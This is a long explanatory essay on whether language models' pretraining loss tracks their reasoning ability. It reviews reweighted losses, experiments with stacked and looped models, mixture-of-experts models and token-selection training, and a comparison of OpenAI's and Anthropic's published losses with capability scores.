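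LongPPL predicted scores on long-context tests much better than ordinary perplexity did, with a correlation that reached −0.96 (negative because lower perplexity is better). Fang and colleagues also used a version of the idea in training, giving more weight to tokens that depend on distant text, and the resulting models did better on a range of benchmarks.

This is strong evidence that frequency weights can hide an ability. But the ability here is using distant information, which in many cases only means finding a name or number and repeating it. The choice of evaluator also limits what LongPPL can measure. If a token depends on a difficult argument 30 pages earlier that the evaluator can't follow, the evaluator will give the token a low probability even with the whole document. The token then gets no weight, and a better model gets no credit for predicting it.

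### Loss on benchmark answers

Another approach uses benchmark questions as the test text and counts only the answers. For a set of Q questions, the loss is

L_task = −(1/Q) · Σ_q (1/m_q) · ln p(correct answer to q | question q)

where m_q is the length of the answer to question q. The words of the question have no weight, and dividing by length keeps long answers from dominating the average.

On the remainder question that Herel and Mikolov published, blank tokens lowered the model's loss on the whole sentence but slightly raised it on the answer. The blank tokens therefore appear to hurt the model if only the answer is counted.

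*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta used this kind of loss to forecast its largest Llama 3 model's score on the ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. Its researchers trained small models with up to 10^22 operations and fitted the relation between compute and the loss on correct answers. They then fitted an S-shaped curve from this loss to the percentage of correct answers, adding the older Llama 2 models to cover a wider range. The forecast from the two curves was only slightly too low for the largest model, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained with about 3,800 times as much compute as the largest of the small models.

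Forecasts of this kind work better on some benchmarks than others. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) also uses small models to predict the results of two larger ones, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion. The predictions were within 2 percentage points of the actual scores on four of eight benchmarks, but were off by an average of 6.9 points on the other four. Results on those four also fluctuated more between copies of the same model saved at neighbouring points in training, which limits how accurate any forecast can be.

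The loss on correct answers can also be misleading on multiple-choice questions. Suppose one model gives the right option a probability of 0.20 and each wrong option less, so it answers correctly with a loss of 1.61 nats. Another model gives the right option 0.30 but a wrong one 0.50, so it answers incorrectly despite having a lower loss of 1.20 nats.

The frequency problem returns when questions need long answers. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tries to predict pass-at-k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, on mathematics and programming problems where the model has to write out the solution. It compares three predictors, one of which is the probability the model gives to a reference solution. Such a solution may have hundreds of tokens, many of them connecting words and notation, and the tokens in the decisive step count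 no more than the rest. A model that prefers a different but equally correct method will also have a high loss on the reference solution.

In all these cases, the people who wrote the benchmark and those who selected it decide which tokens have weight. They can choose tasks that people care about, whereas nobody chose the frequencies of words on the web that way. But public benchmarks are vulnerable to the contamination that led laboratories to test on private code.

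### Weights fitted to benchmark scores

Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024) let benchmark results determine the weights of ordinary web text. In *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*, they assume that the benchmark score of model m depends on a weighted combination of its losses on different websites:

score_m = f(−Σ θ_d · L_{m,d} + noise)

L_{m,d} is model m's loss on text from website d, θ_d is the weight of that website, and f is an increasing function whose exact shape need not be known. Each weight is estimated by comparing models in pairs and checking how consistently the one with the better benchmark score also has the lower loss on that website. The websites where this happens most consistently get the most weight.

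They did this for 90 existing language models and tens of thousands of websites. Their aim was to select training text, so they tested the weights by training new models with 160 million parameters on the highest-ranked material. On all eight benchmarks, these models beat models trained on text selected by DSIR, an established method that looks for text resembling a chosen sample. The new models did about as well as models trained on text from the best selection method in DataComp-LM, a large comparison of such methods.

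The experiment shows that some web text is much more informative about a given ability than other text, and that researchers can find it without choosing it by hand. But the correlations can pick out the wrong websites. With tens of thousands of websites and only 90 models, loss on some sites will correlate with benchmark scores by chance. Loss on others may correlate because the developers of good models also happened to collect that kind of text. The weights also apply to whole websites, so a line of reasoning on a highly ranked site counts no more than the words around it.

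The choice of benchmark indirectly determines the weights, so a different benchmark would give more weight to different websites. A reweighted loss is therefore useful for forecasting a particular benchmark score, but it will not reflect gains in any ability that neither the benchmark nor the heavily weighted text requires.

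## Training experiments in which loss and reasoning come apart

Researchers can test directly whether loss fails to reflect gains in reasoning by training two models on the same text, matching their losses, and comparing how well they reason. The result depends on how the models differ.

### Models that differ only in size and training time

The best evidence that equal loss means equal ability comes from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. They saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens and tested the copies on 12 benchmarks, six in each language. The benchmarks covered factual questions, reading comprehension, common sense, exams and mathematical word problems.

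On each benchmark, all three models' scores fell on the same curve when plotted against loss. A small model trained for a long time scored about as well as a large one trained briefly when their losses were equal. The rank correlation between loss and score was −0.996 on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, and −0.975 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

The curves had different shapes. On the exams and word problems, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats, then began to rise. On the exams, this threshold remained when Du and colleagues measured the probability of the correct answer instead of marking answers right or wrong. So even when loss predicts a score well, how much the score improves for a given fall in loss can range from nothing to a large gain, depending on the starting loss.

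Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 to 500 billion tokens. The scores of these models followed common curves on the easier benchmarks but stayed near chance on the exams and word problems. The evidence on mathematical reasoning therefore comes from the three long training runs.

All of these models had the same training text, tokenizer and basic design, so they probably acquired skills in much the same order, and any given average loss corresponded to roughly the same set of skills. This requires only that models of every size pass through the same combinations of losses on different kinds of token. It is a weaker condition than all those losses falling by the same percentage, in which case the weights would make no difference. Du and colleagues note that they did not study fundamentally different architectures or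 other training algorithms, either of which could change those combinations.

### Growing a model by copying its layers

A Transformer is a stack of layers, each processing the output of the one before. In *On the Inductive Bias of Stacking Towards Improving Reasoning* (2024), Saunshi, Miryoosefi and colleagues started with a shallow model and deepened it in stages, each time copying a block of layers from the middle. This saves compute because the model has fewer layers early in training.

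They compared this method, called MIDAS, with standard training at three model sizes. At the smallest size, both methods used the same 500 billion tokens of web text, Wikipedia, scientific papers and code, in the same order. They trained the models both to continue a text and to fill in missing parts, but they report that the findings also hold for ordinary next-token prediction.

| Parameters | Loss, standard | Loss, stacked | Word problems, standard | Word problems, stacked |
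|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.996 | 2.009 | 23.5 | 29.0 |
| 2 billion | 1.926 | 1.929 | 27.1 | 38.2 |
| 8 billion | 1.841 | 1.844 | 34.9 | 43.1 |

The scores are percentages of math word problems solved. The models had a calculator for the arithmetic, so the test mainly measured whether they could set up the right calculation.

With either method, models with lower loss scored higher, as Du and colleagues also found. But at every size, the stacked model scored higher than the standard one despite having a slightly higher loss. The stacked model with 2 billion parameters even beat the standard model with 8 billion. The 8-billion model's loss was 0.088 nats lower than the stacked model's and 0.085 lower than the smaller standard model's. These results are compatible with those of Du and colleagues because each training method has its own curve relating loss to reasoning, and changing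 the method can move a model to a different curve.

This makes a large difference to estimates of progress. Stacking made training of the 2-billion-parameter model 1.24 times as fast and left it with almost the same loss, so its compute-equivalent gain measured by loss is slightly below 1.24. Measured by word problems, the gain is larger than 5, because the standard 8-billion-parameter model needed about five times as much compute and still scored lower. (This assumes that both models saw the same number of tokens and that compute is proportional to model size.)

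The exact figure is uncertain because scores on word problems are noisy. An older stacking method, which copies the last layers instead of the middle ones, scored 23.5 with one training schedule and 17.3 with another, although the second had the lower loss. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole advantage of MIDAS, because all five versions trained at the smallest size beat the standard model by at least 3.5 points.

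Factual knowledge followed the loss much more closely. On questions the models had to answer from memory, the 8-billion-parameter models scored 21.1 with standard training and 21.8 with stacking. At 1 billion parameters, the stacked model was slightly worse.

### Running the same layers several times

After stacking, the copied layers stayed similar throughout training. This suggested a comparison with looped models, which run the same layers several times. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) trained such models on 250 billion tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of English text. Their standard model had 24 layers and 1 billion parameters. Running 12 layers twice takes the same computation but needs half as many layer parameters.

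| Model | Loss in nats | Facts from memory | Word problems | Simple reasoning puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 layers | 2.00 | 11.2 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
| 12 layers, run once | 2.10 | 8.2 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| 12 layers, run twice | 2.07 | 9.3 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 4 layers, run once | 2.31 | 1.8 | 9.7 | 19.4 |
| 4 layers, run six times | 2.17 | 6.7 | 24.8 | 56.9 |

The losses here are the logarithms of the published perplexities. The puzzles test whether a model can follow a chain of assignments. For example, given a=1, b=2, c=a and d=b, it has to work out that d is 2.

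The model that ran 4 layers six times did better on the puzzles than the 24-layer model, even though its loss was 0.17 nats higher and it recalled far fewer facts. Every other looped model that matched the 24-layer model's compute also did better on the puzzles. Looping didn't reliably improve scores on word problems. Running 12 layers twice gave a higher score than the 24-layer model, but running 8 layers three times gave 28.4 and running 6 layers four times gave 29.8, both close to the 24-layer model's 29.3. Still, the looped models often matched the 24-layer model on word problems despite having much higher losses.

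An addition experiment by Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues suggests why. They trained small models to add up to 32 three-digit numbers, a task that takes many steps but can use the same procedure for each. With 32 numbers, a single layer was right 0.0 per cent of the time when run once and 99.6 per cent of the time when run twelve times, almost as often as a model with twelve separate layers. Facts are different, because knowing one person's birthplace doesn't help a model work out another's. Each new fact takes up storage, and looping a layer adds computation without adding parameters to store facts in.

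The team also got some of the benefit without increasing the loss. They kept all 24 layers separate but added a training penalty that encouraged blocks of layers to resemble one another. In the best version, perplexity was 7.38, compared with 7.40 for the standard model, while the score on word problems rose from 29.3 to 36.4 and the score on the puzzles from 47.5 to 57.2. With three other block sizes, perplexity was between 7.40 and 7.51 and word-problem scores were between 31.0 and 32.8. Since the models had the same size and training data, the comparison is one of the clearest examples of better reasoning at an almost unchanged loss.

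Frequency weighting could produce such a result, because even a large improvement on rare reasoning steps barely lowers the average loss. But average losses can't show whether this happened, because the models might instead differ in how well they apply what they learned to unfamiliar tasks, while having similar losses on every group of tokens in the training text.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) later used looping on a larger scale. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, they trained two models called Ouro, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, on 7.7 trillion tokens. The models run their layers up to four times. A gate can stop the looping early, and the researchers trained it to continue when another pass would noticeably lower the token's loss. On most benchmarks, the two models matched standard models with 4 and 8 billion parameters respectively.

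This mainly saves memory. Four passes take roughly four times as much computation as one, so the smaller Ouro model uses about as much per token as a standard model with 5.6 billion parameters. The comparisons with other developers' models also involve different training data. Zhu and colleagues ran controlled experiments that are more relevant here. They found that looped and standard models could store about the same amount of knowledge, roughly 2 bits per parameter. The looped models were much better at combining facts, as when a question requires finding a person's employer and then the city where that employer is based.

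### Adding storage with experts and lookup tables

Conversely, developers can add parameters without adding much computation. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many alternative blocks, called experts, and the model uses only a few of them for each token. In a standard, or dense, model, every token passes through all the parameters. Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture of Parrots*, compared the two designs on artificial tasks and in ordinary language models.

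In one artificial task, models memorised a phone book of invented names and eight-digit numbers. How much they could memorise depended on their total number of parameters, even when they used only 2 of 64 experts for each token. A mixture-of-experts model that used 42 million parameters per token did better than a dense model with ten times as many. In the other task, models had to find the shortest path between two points in a network of 50. Making a dense model wider helped with this task, but adding experts did not consistently help.

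The team also proved that a single-layer mixture-of-experts model can't determine whether two points in a graph are connected by a path of exactly two steps if the vectors it uses to represent tokens are too short. This holds no matter how many experts the model has, whereas a sufficiently wide dense model can solve the problem.

For the language experiments, Jelassi and colleagues trained 20-layer models of various widths on about 63 billion tokens. They trained one set on educational web text, synthetic textbooks and Wikipedia, and another on mathematical text. With the same total number of parameters, mixture-of-experts models were about as good as dense ones at recalling facts but worse at common-sense reasoning and mathematics.

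When the researchers compared models with equal perplexity instead, the mixture-of-experts models knew more facts than the dense ones and reasoned about as well. The experiment therefore shows that loss understates the knowledge of mixture-of-experts models, not that it overstates their reasoning. If a mixture-of-experts design lets developers reach a given loss with less compute, these results suggest that it also lets them reach the corresponding level of reasoning with less compute, although the model may need many more total parameters.

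*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) introduces Engram, a DeepSeek design that stores information in a table. The model uses short sequences of tokens to look up stored values, then combines them with its own calculations depending on the context. Developers must divide a fixed number of parameters between this table and the model's experts, and DeepSeek used its rule for dividing them to build a model with 27 billion parameters.

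Adding a lookup table to a model could improve its reasoning as well as its recall of facts and stock phrases. If the table handles familiar names and expressions, the other layers may have more capacity left for reasoning. Since both abilities could improve, reasoning at a given loss could be either better or worse than without the table.

### Giving uncertain tokens more weight in training

The experiments so far changed the model and left the training objective alone. Researchers can also change the weights in the objective itself, so that training no longer minimises the ordinary loss. Su, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MiLe Loss*, gave each token a weight of

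(1 + H)^γ

where H is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the next token and γ is a constant. If γ is 0, every token has a weight of 1, as usual. If γ is 1, a token about which the model is certain still has a weight of 1, but one that the model finds as uncertain as a coin toss has a weight of 1.69.

Su and colleagues trained models with 468 million, 1.2 billion and 6.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from the Pile. With γ at 1, the largest model's perplexity rose from 5.473 to 5.492, a loss increase of 0.0035 nats. They divided token types by frequency to find the source of the change. Perplexity fell noticeably on the less common types but rose imperceptibly on the most common ones, which outweighed the rest because they make up 80 per cent of the text.

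The model with the higher average loss did better on most tests. It averaged 59.7 on common-sense benchmarks with five worked examples, compared with 58.7 for the lower-loss model. On TriviaQA with no examples, it scored 20.6, compared with 17.1. Setting γ to 2 raised the loss by 0.024 nats over ordinary training, but the common-sense score was still better.

The gains were largest in factual knowledge, so the experiment is better evidence that frequency weighting hides knowledge of rare things than that it hides reasoning. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing would score 25, the score rose only from 29.4 to 29.7. The loss and the scores don't always conflict, since perplexity with γ at 0.5 was 5.467, slightly lower than with ordinary training.

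### Choosing which tokens to learn from

Uncertain tokens are not always worth learning. A random serial number is very hard to predict, but no amount of training will help. Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *Rho-1*, therefore used a second model to select tokens. They first trained this reference model on text of the kind they wanted the main model to learn. They then calculated an excess loss for each token,

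excess loss = loss of the main model − loss of the reference model

and updated the main model using only the tokens with the largest excess. Suppose a digit in a worked solution has a loss of 3.0 under the main model and 0.5 under the reference model. Its excess loss is 2.5, so it is probably worth learning. A serial number with a loss of 9.0 under both models has an excess of zero.

Lin and colleagues first trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model further in the ordinary way, on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web text, and tracked its loss on about 320,000 held-out tokens. The loss fell markedly on only 26 per cent of these tokens. It stayed low on 51 per cent, stayed high on 11 per cent, and rose on 12 per cent.

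They then trained the same starting model on the same text, but used only 60 per cent of the tokens to update it. Its average score on nine mathematics tests was 38.1, compared with 21.6 after ordinary training. For a 7-billion-parameter model, using 70 per cent of the tokens raised the average from 55.8 to 66.2. In both cases, the remaining tokens still served as context.

Much of this gain came from the reference model. Lin and colleagues had trained it on 500 million tokens of high-quality mathematical material, including problems and solutions written by GPT models, so the selection passed on information about what good mathematical text looks like. In a further experiment, they trained the reference model on the ordinary web text instead and selected tokens by its own loss and uncertainty.

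| Training of the 1.1-billion-parameter model | Average on six mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| All tokens | 21.5 |
| Selected tokens, reference model trained on web text | 24.8 |
| Selected tokens, reference model trained on curated mathematics | 44.1 |

The table uses the six tests with results for all three models. Without the curated material, selection improved the average by 3.3 points instead of 22.6. Frequency weights alone therefore explain at most a small part of the headline result, much less than choosing the weights to match the intended use.

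Lin and colleagues also compared loss with accuracy in copies of the model saved during training. Accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks rose as the loss on the selected tokens fell, but a lower loss on the unselected tokens was not associated with higher accuracy. This comparison covers only five copies from one training run, so it can't establish which tokens caused the improvement.

### The same predictions from different methods

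In all these cases, the improvement might show up in the loss if the tokens were weighted suitably. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, found differences that would not show up under any weighting. They generated artificial sentences from known rules, so they could calculate the exact probability of every token and hence the lowest possible loss. Their models predicted a hidden token from the words on both sides of it.

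For one dataset, Liu and colleagues trained two models with 235 million parameters each, one in the ordinary way and one with an additional objective designed to make it worse at later tasks while keeping its loss the same. They tested the models by training a simple classifier to identify parts of a sentence's grammatical structure from the models' internal values. They also tested a lookup table containing the exact probabilities.

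| Model | Loss in nats | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9 | 49.2 |
| Training designed to harm later performance | 3.206 | 83.1 | 42.3 |
| Exact lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2 | 39.7 |

The lookup table had the best possible loss and the worst accuracy. Its probabilities were exactly right for every token, so its loss would still be the best possible however the tokens were weighted. The classifier was less accurate when it used the table's contents than when it used the internal values of an imperfect model.

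The same paper illustrates the difference with a simplified case in which sentences consist of equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and a model has to fill in one hidden bracket. It can do this by counting the two kinds of bracket or by memorising the answers using a large number of arbitrary features. Both methods can predict every hidden bracket perfectly, but only counting also works on strings with unequal numbers of each.

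Liu and colleagues proved that, in this setting, the solution that carries over is the flattest one, meaning the one whose loss increases least when its parameters change slightly. They also showed that the random variation in ordinary training tends to move a model towards flatter solutions once its loss has reached the minimum. In their experiments, models continued to improve on later tasks after the loss had stopped falling, and larger models did better than smaller ones with almost the same loss.

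That last result seems to contradict the finding that size makes no difference at equal loss. Du and colleagues reply that the result applies only near the loss floor, and that large language models are usually far from it. They also tested models by asking them questions directly, while Liu and colleagues fitted a classifier or trained the models further. This is a reasonable answer to the experiments on artificial text, but it doesn't explain the results from the stacked and looped models. Those models also answered questions directly, and they can't have been near the floor, because larger models trained on the same kind of text had a clearly lower loss.

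### From small models to current systems

The largest pair of models compared had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems. Stacking raised scores on word problems by 5.5 points at 1 billion parameters, 11.1 at 2 billion and 8.2 at 8 billion. The gain did not disappear as the models grew, but three sizes are too few to predict how large it would be in a model a hundred times larger.

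The tasks were also easy by current standards. Even after further training on GSM8K, the stacked 8-billion-parameter model solved only 15.2 per cent of the benchmark's problems without a calculator, compared with 12.3 per cent for the standard model. Current systems solve nearly all such problems, so only harder ones could show whether stacking still gives an advantage.

Written reasoning could reduce the benefit of some designs, such as looping. A current model can write thousands of tokens of reasoning before answering, and each token gives it another step of computation. Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues proved that a looped model can, in principle, reproduce a given number of these steps with the same number of loops. If loops and written steps help in similar ways, a model that writes long solutions may gain less from looping than the small models did. Reinforcement learning could also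 narrow or widen the differences between base models.

The result for experts may apply more readily to leading models, because many of them already use experts. It suggests that lowering loss by adding experts does improve reasoning, but the models tested were small and trained relatively little.

The small experiments still give reason for caution in comparing models built years apart. Du and colleagues found a single curve because they kept the data and design fixed. Developers change the data, design and training methods over time, so an older and a newer model with the same loss may not reason equally well. These experiments can't determine how large the difference is in practice. That requires comparing released models, including how well OpenAI's models reason at each level of loss without writing out their steps.

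## Comparing loss with capability across released models

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published the losses of their models, including some unreleased ones. Anyone can now compare those losses with the same models' benchmark scores. The two companies' chief scientists both value loss as a research tool but disagree about how much of a model's ability it captures.

### Prediction as compression

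Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most of the seemingly separate techniques in modern AI harness intelligence that comes from the simpler process of training a model to compress a very large body of text. A model that predicts text better can also compress it better, and Pachocki expects progress in compression to explain much of the progress in what AI systems can do.

Arithmetic shows why good compression can require ability. Suppose a text contains 1,000 lines such as "387 × 642 = 248454". A model that can't multiply and treats all six-digit answers as equally likely needs about 20 bits for each answer, or 20,000 bits in total, while a model that can multiply needs almost none. But the saving depends on how many products the text contains, so there is no reason to expect loss to fall in proportion to the value of the new ability.

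Loss also has practical advantages. It covers a broad range of abilities in one number, saturates later than benchmark scores do, and may give early warning of abilities that nobody has tested for. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese news report, lists these advantages in its account of Pachocki's proposal. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also notes that loss has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

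On OpenAI's sample of its own code, GPT-4o has a loss of 0.904, GPT-6.2 Astra has 0.761, and an unreleased model from November 2026 has 0.732. Perplexity fell from 2.47 for GPT-4o to 2.08 for the unreleased model. Most of the decline came after early 2026, when the loss began to fall about seven times as fast, by Cotra and Denain's calculation.

In 2024, researchers measured how well about 30 public models compressed recent text and compared the results with the models' scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, programming and mathematics. Models that compressed the text better scored higher, and the relation was close to linear, with a correlation of about −0.95 between compressed size and score. The researchers mostly tested base models, so post-training could have had little effect on the relation.

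Even a correlation this close leaves about 10 per cent of the variance in scores unexplained. If the standard deviation of scores were 15 points across all the models, it would still be about 4.7 points among models with the same loss. The correlation is also high partly because the models ranged from weak to strong. Loss is less reliable for comparing two models of similar strength, which is usually what people want to do.

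### Changes that move the loss but not the ability

Loss can differ between models for reasons unrelated to how good they are, such as a change of tokenizer. GPT-4o's tokenizer, o200k, has a vocabulary about twice as large as that of GPT-4's tokenizer, cl100k, so it usually splits a text into fewer tokens. This raises the loss per token of an equally good model. Don't Worry About the Vase warns that OpenAI may not have corrected its figures for this change.

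For example, if o200k splits OpenAI's code into 3 per cent fewer tokens, a loss of 0.900 becomes 0.928. That increase of 0.028 is larger than the typical yearly fall in loss before 2026.

The correction matters because GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar losses on the published curve. Don't Worry About the Vase concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning models, with the larger GPT-4.5 as the exception. If OpenAI did not correct for the tokenizer, its base models improved more over those years than the curve suggests. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 also have similar losses, but the tokenizer change from cl100k to o200k can't explain that, because both models came after it.

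Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, worries about changes in training. According to 机器之心's account, Kaplan gives several examples of choices that can raise a base model's loss without making the finished model worse:

- Developers normally make smaller and smaller adjustments to the parameters towards the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss. They could change that schedule.
- They could train the model on an additional objective alongside next-token prediction.
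- They could use text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage instead of predicting one token after another.
- They could leave the test text in a format unlike the training text.

A developer has little commercial reason to avoid changes that raise the base model's loss but improve the finished model, because customers pay for the finished model and never see that loss. In a small example, Su and colleagues gave uncertain tokens more weight in training, which raised the ordinary loss slightly, but the models did better on most tests.

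### Equal losses and unequal scores

Kaplan mainly objects that loss leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning. The evidence is a set of models for which Anthropic has both a loss and a capability score. 机器之心 took the following figures for OpenAI's models from Anthropic's charts, and oaoage also took the first four.

| OpenAI model | Loss in nats | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
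| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's code, but they score 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits on loss and cross them only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan replied that such a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 sooner than o3, which is more capable, and could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be riskier.

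If the table included only GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra, loss would seem to determine capability almost perfectly. GPT-4.5 scores 10 points more than GPT-4o, with a loss 0.028 lower. Extending the line through those two models to GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 predicts a score of 178, less than two points from the actual 176.4. But the same line predicts 127 for o1 and just under 128 for o3, missing their actual scores by about 15 and 21 points. The close fit for GPT-6.2 Astra must be partly a coincidence, since that model also had the reasoning training that GPT-4.5 lacked.

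### What the capability score includes

The scores come from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, this version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic. Few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so the scores are not directly comparable with those that Epoch AI publishes. The two versions do give similar scores for o1 and o3, at least. Epoch AI scores o1 at 142.7 and o3 at 147.1, with 90 per cent confidence intervals that do not overlap, so o3's advantage doesn't depend on Anthropic's choice of benchmarks.

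Both versions use item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of questions together. In its standard form, the expected score of model m on benchmark b is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s_b · (A_m − D_b)))

A_m is the model's ability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and s_b determines how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty is expected to score 50 per cent. The fitting procedure sets these values to match the known results as closely as possible. The published scores are the rescaled abilities.

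The capability score is therefore an index too. It depends more on benchmarks that separate models sharply, and it leaves out any ability that no benchmark tests. Most benchmarks have answers that a program can check, and developers use similar problems for reinforcement learning, so the score may make the benefit of reinforcement learning look broader than it is. Some of what GPT-4.5 gained from its lower loss, such as wider knowledge or better prose, could add little to its score. That might explain part of the reversal between GPT-4.5 and o3, although o3's gains on the tested problems are still real.

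The comparison between companies is also biased. 机器之心 points out that Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public configuration. Comparisons within one company's series are safer.

### A wrong weight and a missing item

Loss can fail to reflect a gain in capability either because the capability has little weight in the loss or because the loss doesn't measure it at all. A consumer price index can miss changes in the same two ways. In the earlier example, the price of medicine had little effect on the index because medicine had a small weight. People who spend half their money on medicine can recalculate the index with their own weights. But consumer price indices leave out income tax, so no choice of weights will make the index reflect a doubling of a household's tax bill.

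When a base model gets better at reasoning, its loss falls on the tokens that require reasoning. Those tokens count toward the average loss, though their weight may be tiny. Gains from reinforcement learning after pretraining don't change the base model's loss. Two products built on the same base model therefore have the same pretraining loss on every token, and any weighted average of those losses is the same for both, even one that counts only reasoning steps, rare words or benchmark answers.

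The loss index probably omits whatever makes o1 score differently from GPT-4o. Their losses are the same to three decimal places, as expected if OpenAI built both on one base model. The three Claude Sonnet models look like a similar case. In these cases, changing the token weights could not recover the difference in scores.

The reversal between GPT-4.5 and o3 is less simple because their base models differ, but comparing each with GPT-4o helps to separate the causes. Neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4o had o3's extensive reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, and loss ranks these two correctly, since GPT-4.5's loss is 0.028 nats lower than GPT-4o's and its score is 10 points higher. At that rate, o3's loss, which is 0.002 nats below GPT-4o's, would account for less than one point of its 22-point lead over GPT-4o, leaving about 21 points to be explained by post-training. Matching o3's score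 through lower loss alone would take a loss about 0.062 nats below GPT-4o's, or nearly three years of progress at the pace before 2026.

The evidence that the token-frequency weights are wrong comes mainly from experiments on base models, and none of Kaplan's comparisons shows it. For example, Saunshi and colleagues' stacked models solved more word problems than standard models at an almost equal loss. Ivanov found that scores at a fixed loss rise by 6.9 points a year among released open-weight models, but this figure combines gains from post-training with any differences between base models that have the same loss.

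Two base models with the same published loss can also differ in a skill to which the loss gives too little weight. Suppose one has learned a kind of inference that the other has not, and this lowers its loss by 1 nat on one token in 10,000. Its average loss is then lower by only 0.0001, so both losses could still be published as 0.279. After the same reinforcement learning, the better model might improve much more, because it already occasionally solves problems that the other never solves, and the training rewards those successes. An outsider would attribute the whole difference to reinforcement learning, although part of it came from the base model's skill.

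Researchers could find out how much each fault contributes by giving the same post-training to several base models with equal losses. If the finished models still differed, post-training alone could not explain the difference. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published such a test for its leading models.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability or brings it out

Reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model's answers without teaching it many new facts. A model that gets each step of a ten-step problem right 80 per cent of the time, and cannot correct its mistakes, solves the problem in 11 per cent of attempts. If training teaches it to check its work, and each step then succeeds 98 per cent of the time, it solves the problem in 82 per cent of attempts. The base model may already have had all the skills needed for each step.

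This is close to Pachocki's view that other methods harness the intelligence that comes from pretraining. Raschka makes a similar division: pretraining gives a model knowledge, post-training lets it use that knowledge, and the surrounding software lets it apply that knowledge to a task. On this account, loss measures potential, and the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 was potential that OpenAI had not yet learned to use.

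No one knows how much potential a given loss represents. Someone who saw GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 and its score of 127 could not have known that 149 was possible, and better post-training might produce 160 from the same base model. No single low score can refute a claim about potential, because the developers may not have used that potential yet. Reinforcement learning can also add information that was not in the pretraining text. Every time a program checks an answer, the model learns whether an approach works, including approaches that no person has written down. With enough such training, it becomes hard to distinguish bringing out an ability from creating one.

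Kaplan's view fits the history of the capability scores better than the history of the losses. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best capability score began rising 90 per cent faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared and developers began to rely more on reinforcement learning. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI puts the rate at 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. OpenAI's published losses show no comparable improvement in 2024. The timing matches only approximately, since OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September, five months after the estimated acceleration.

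In the notes titled *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist adds that the 2024 acceleration was at OpenAI, not Anthropic. Anthropic's scores began to rise about twice as fast only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that each company sped up when it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and questions the popular explanation that coding agents had begun to speed up Anthropic's research.

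The loss of Anthropic's models fell from 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, after staying level for three successive Sonnet models. Better base models and more reinforcement learning could both have contributed, and the dates alone are not enough to determine how much each did.

### Recent Claude models

Anthropic's figures for 2026 are more favourable to loss. The table lists released and internal models in order of loss.

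| Anthropic model | Loss in nats | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

(The losses are much lower than OpenAI's because the companies use different test text.)

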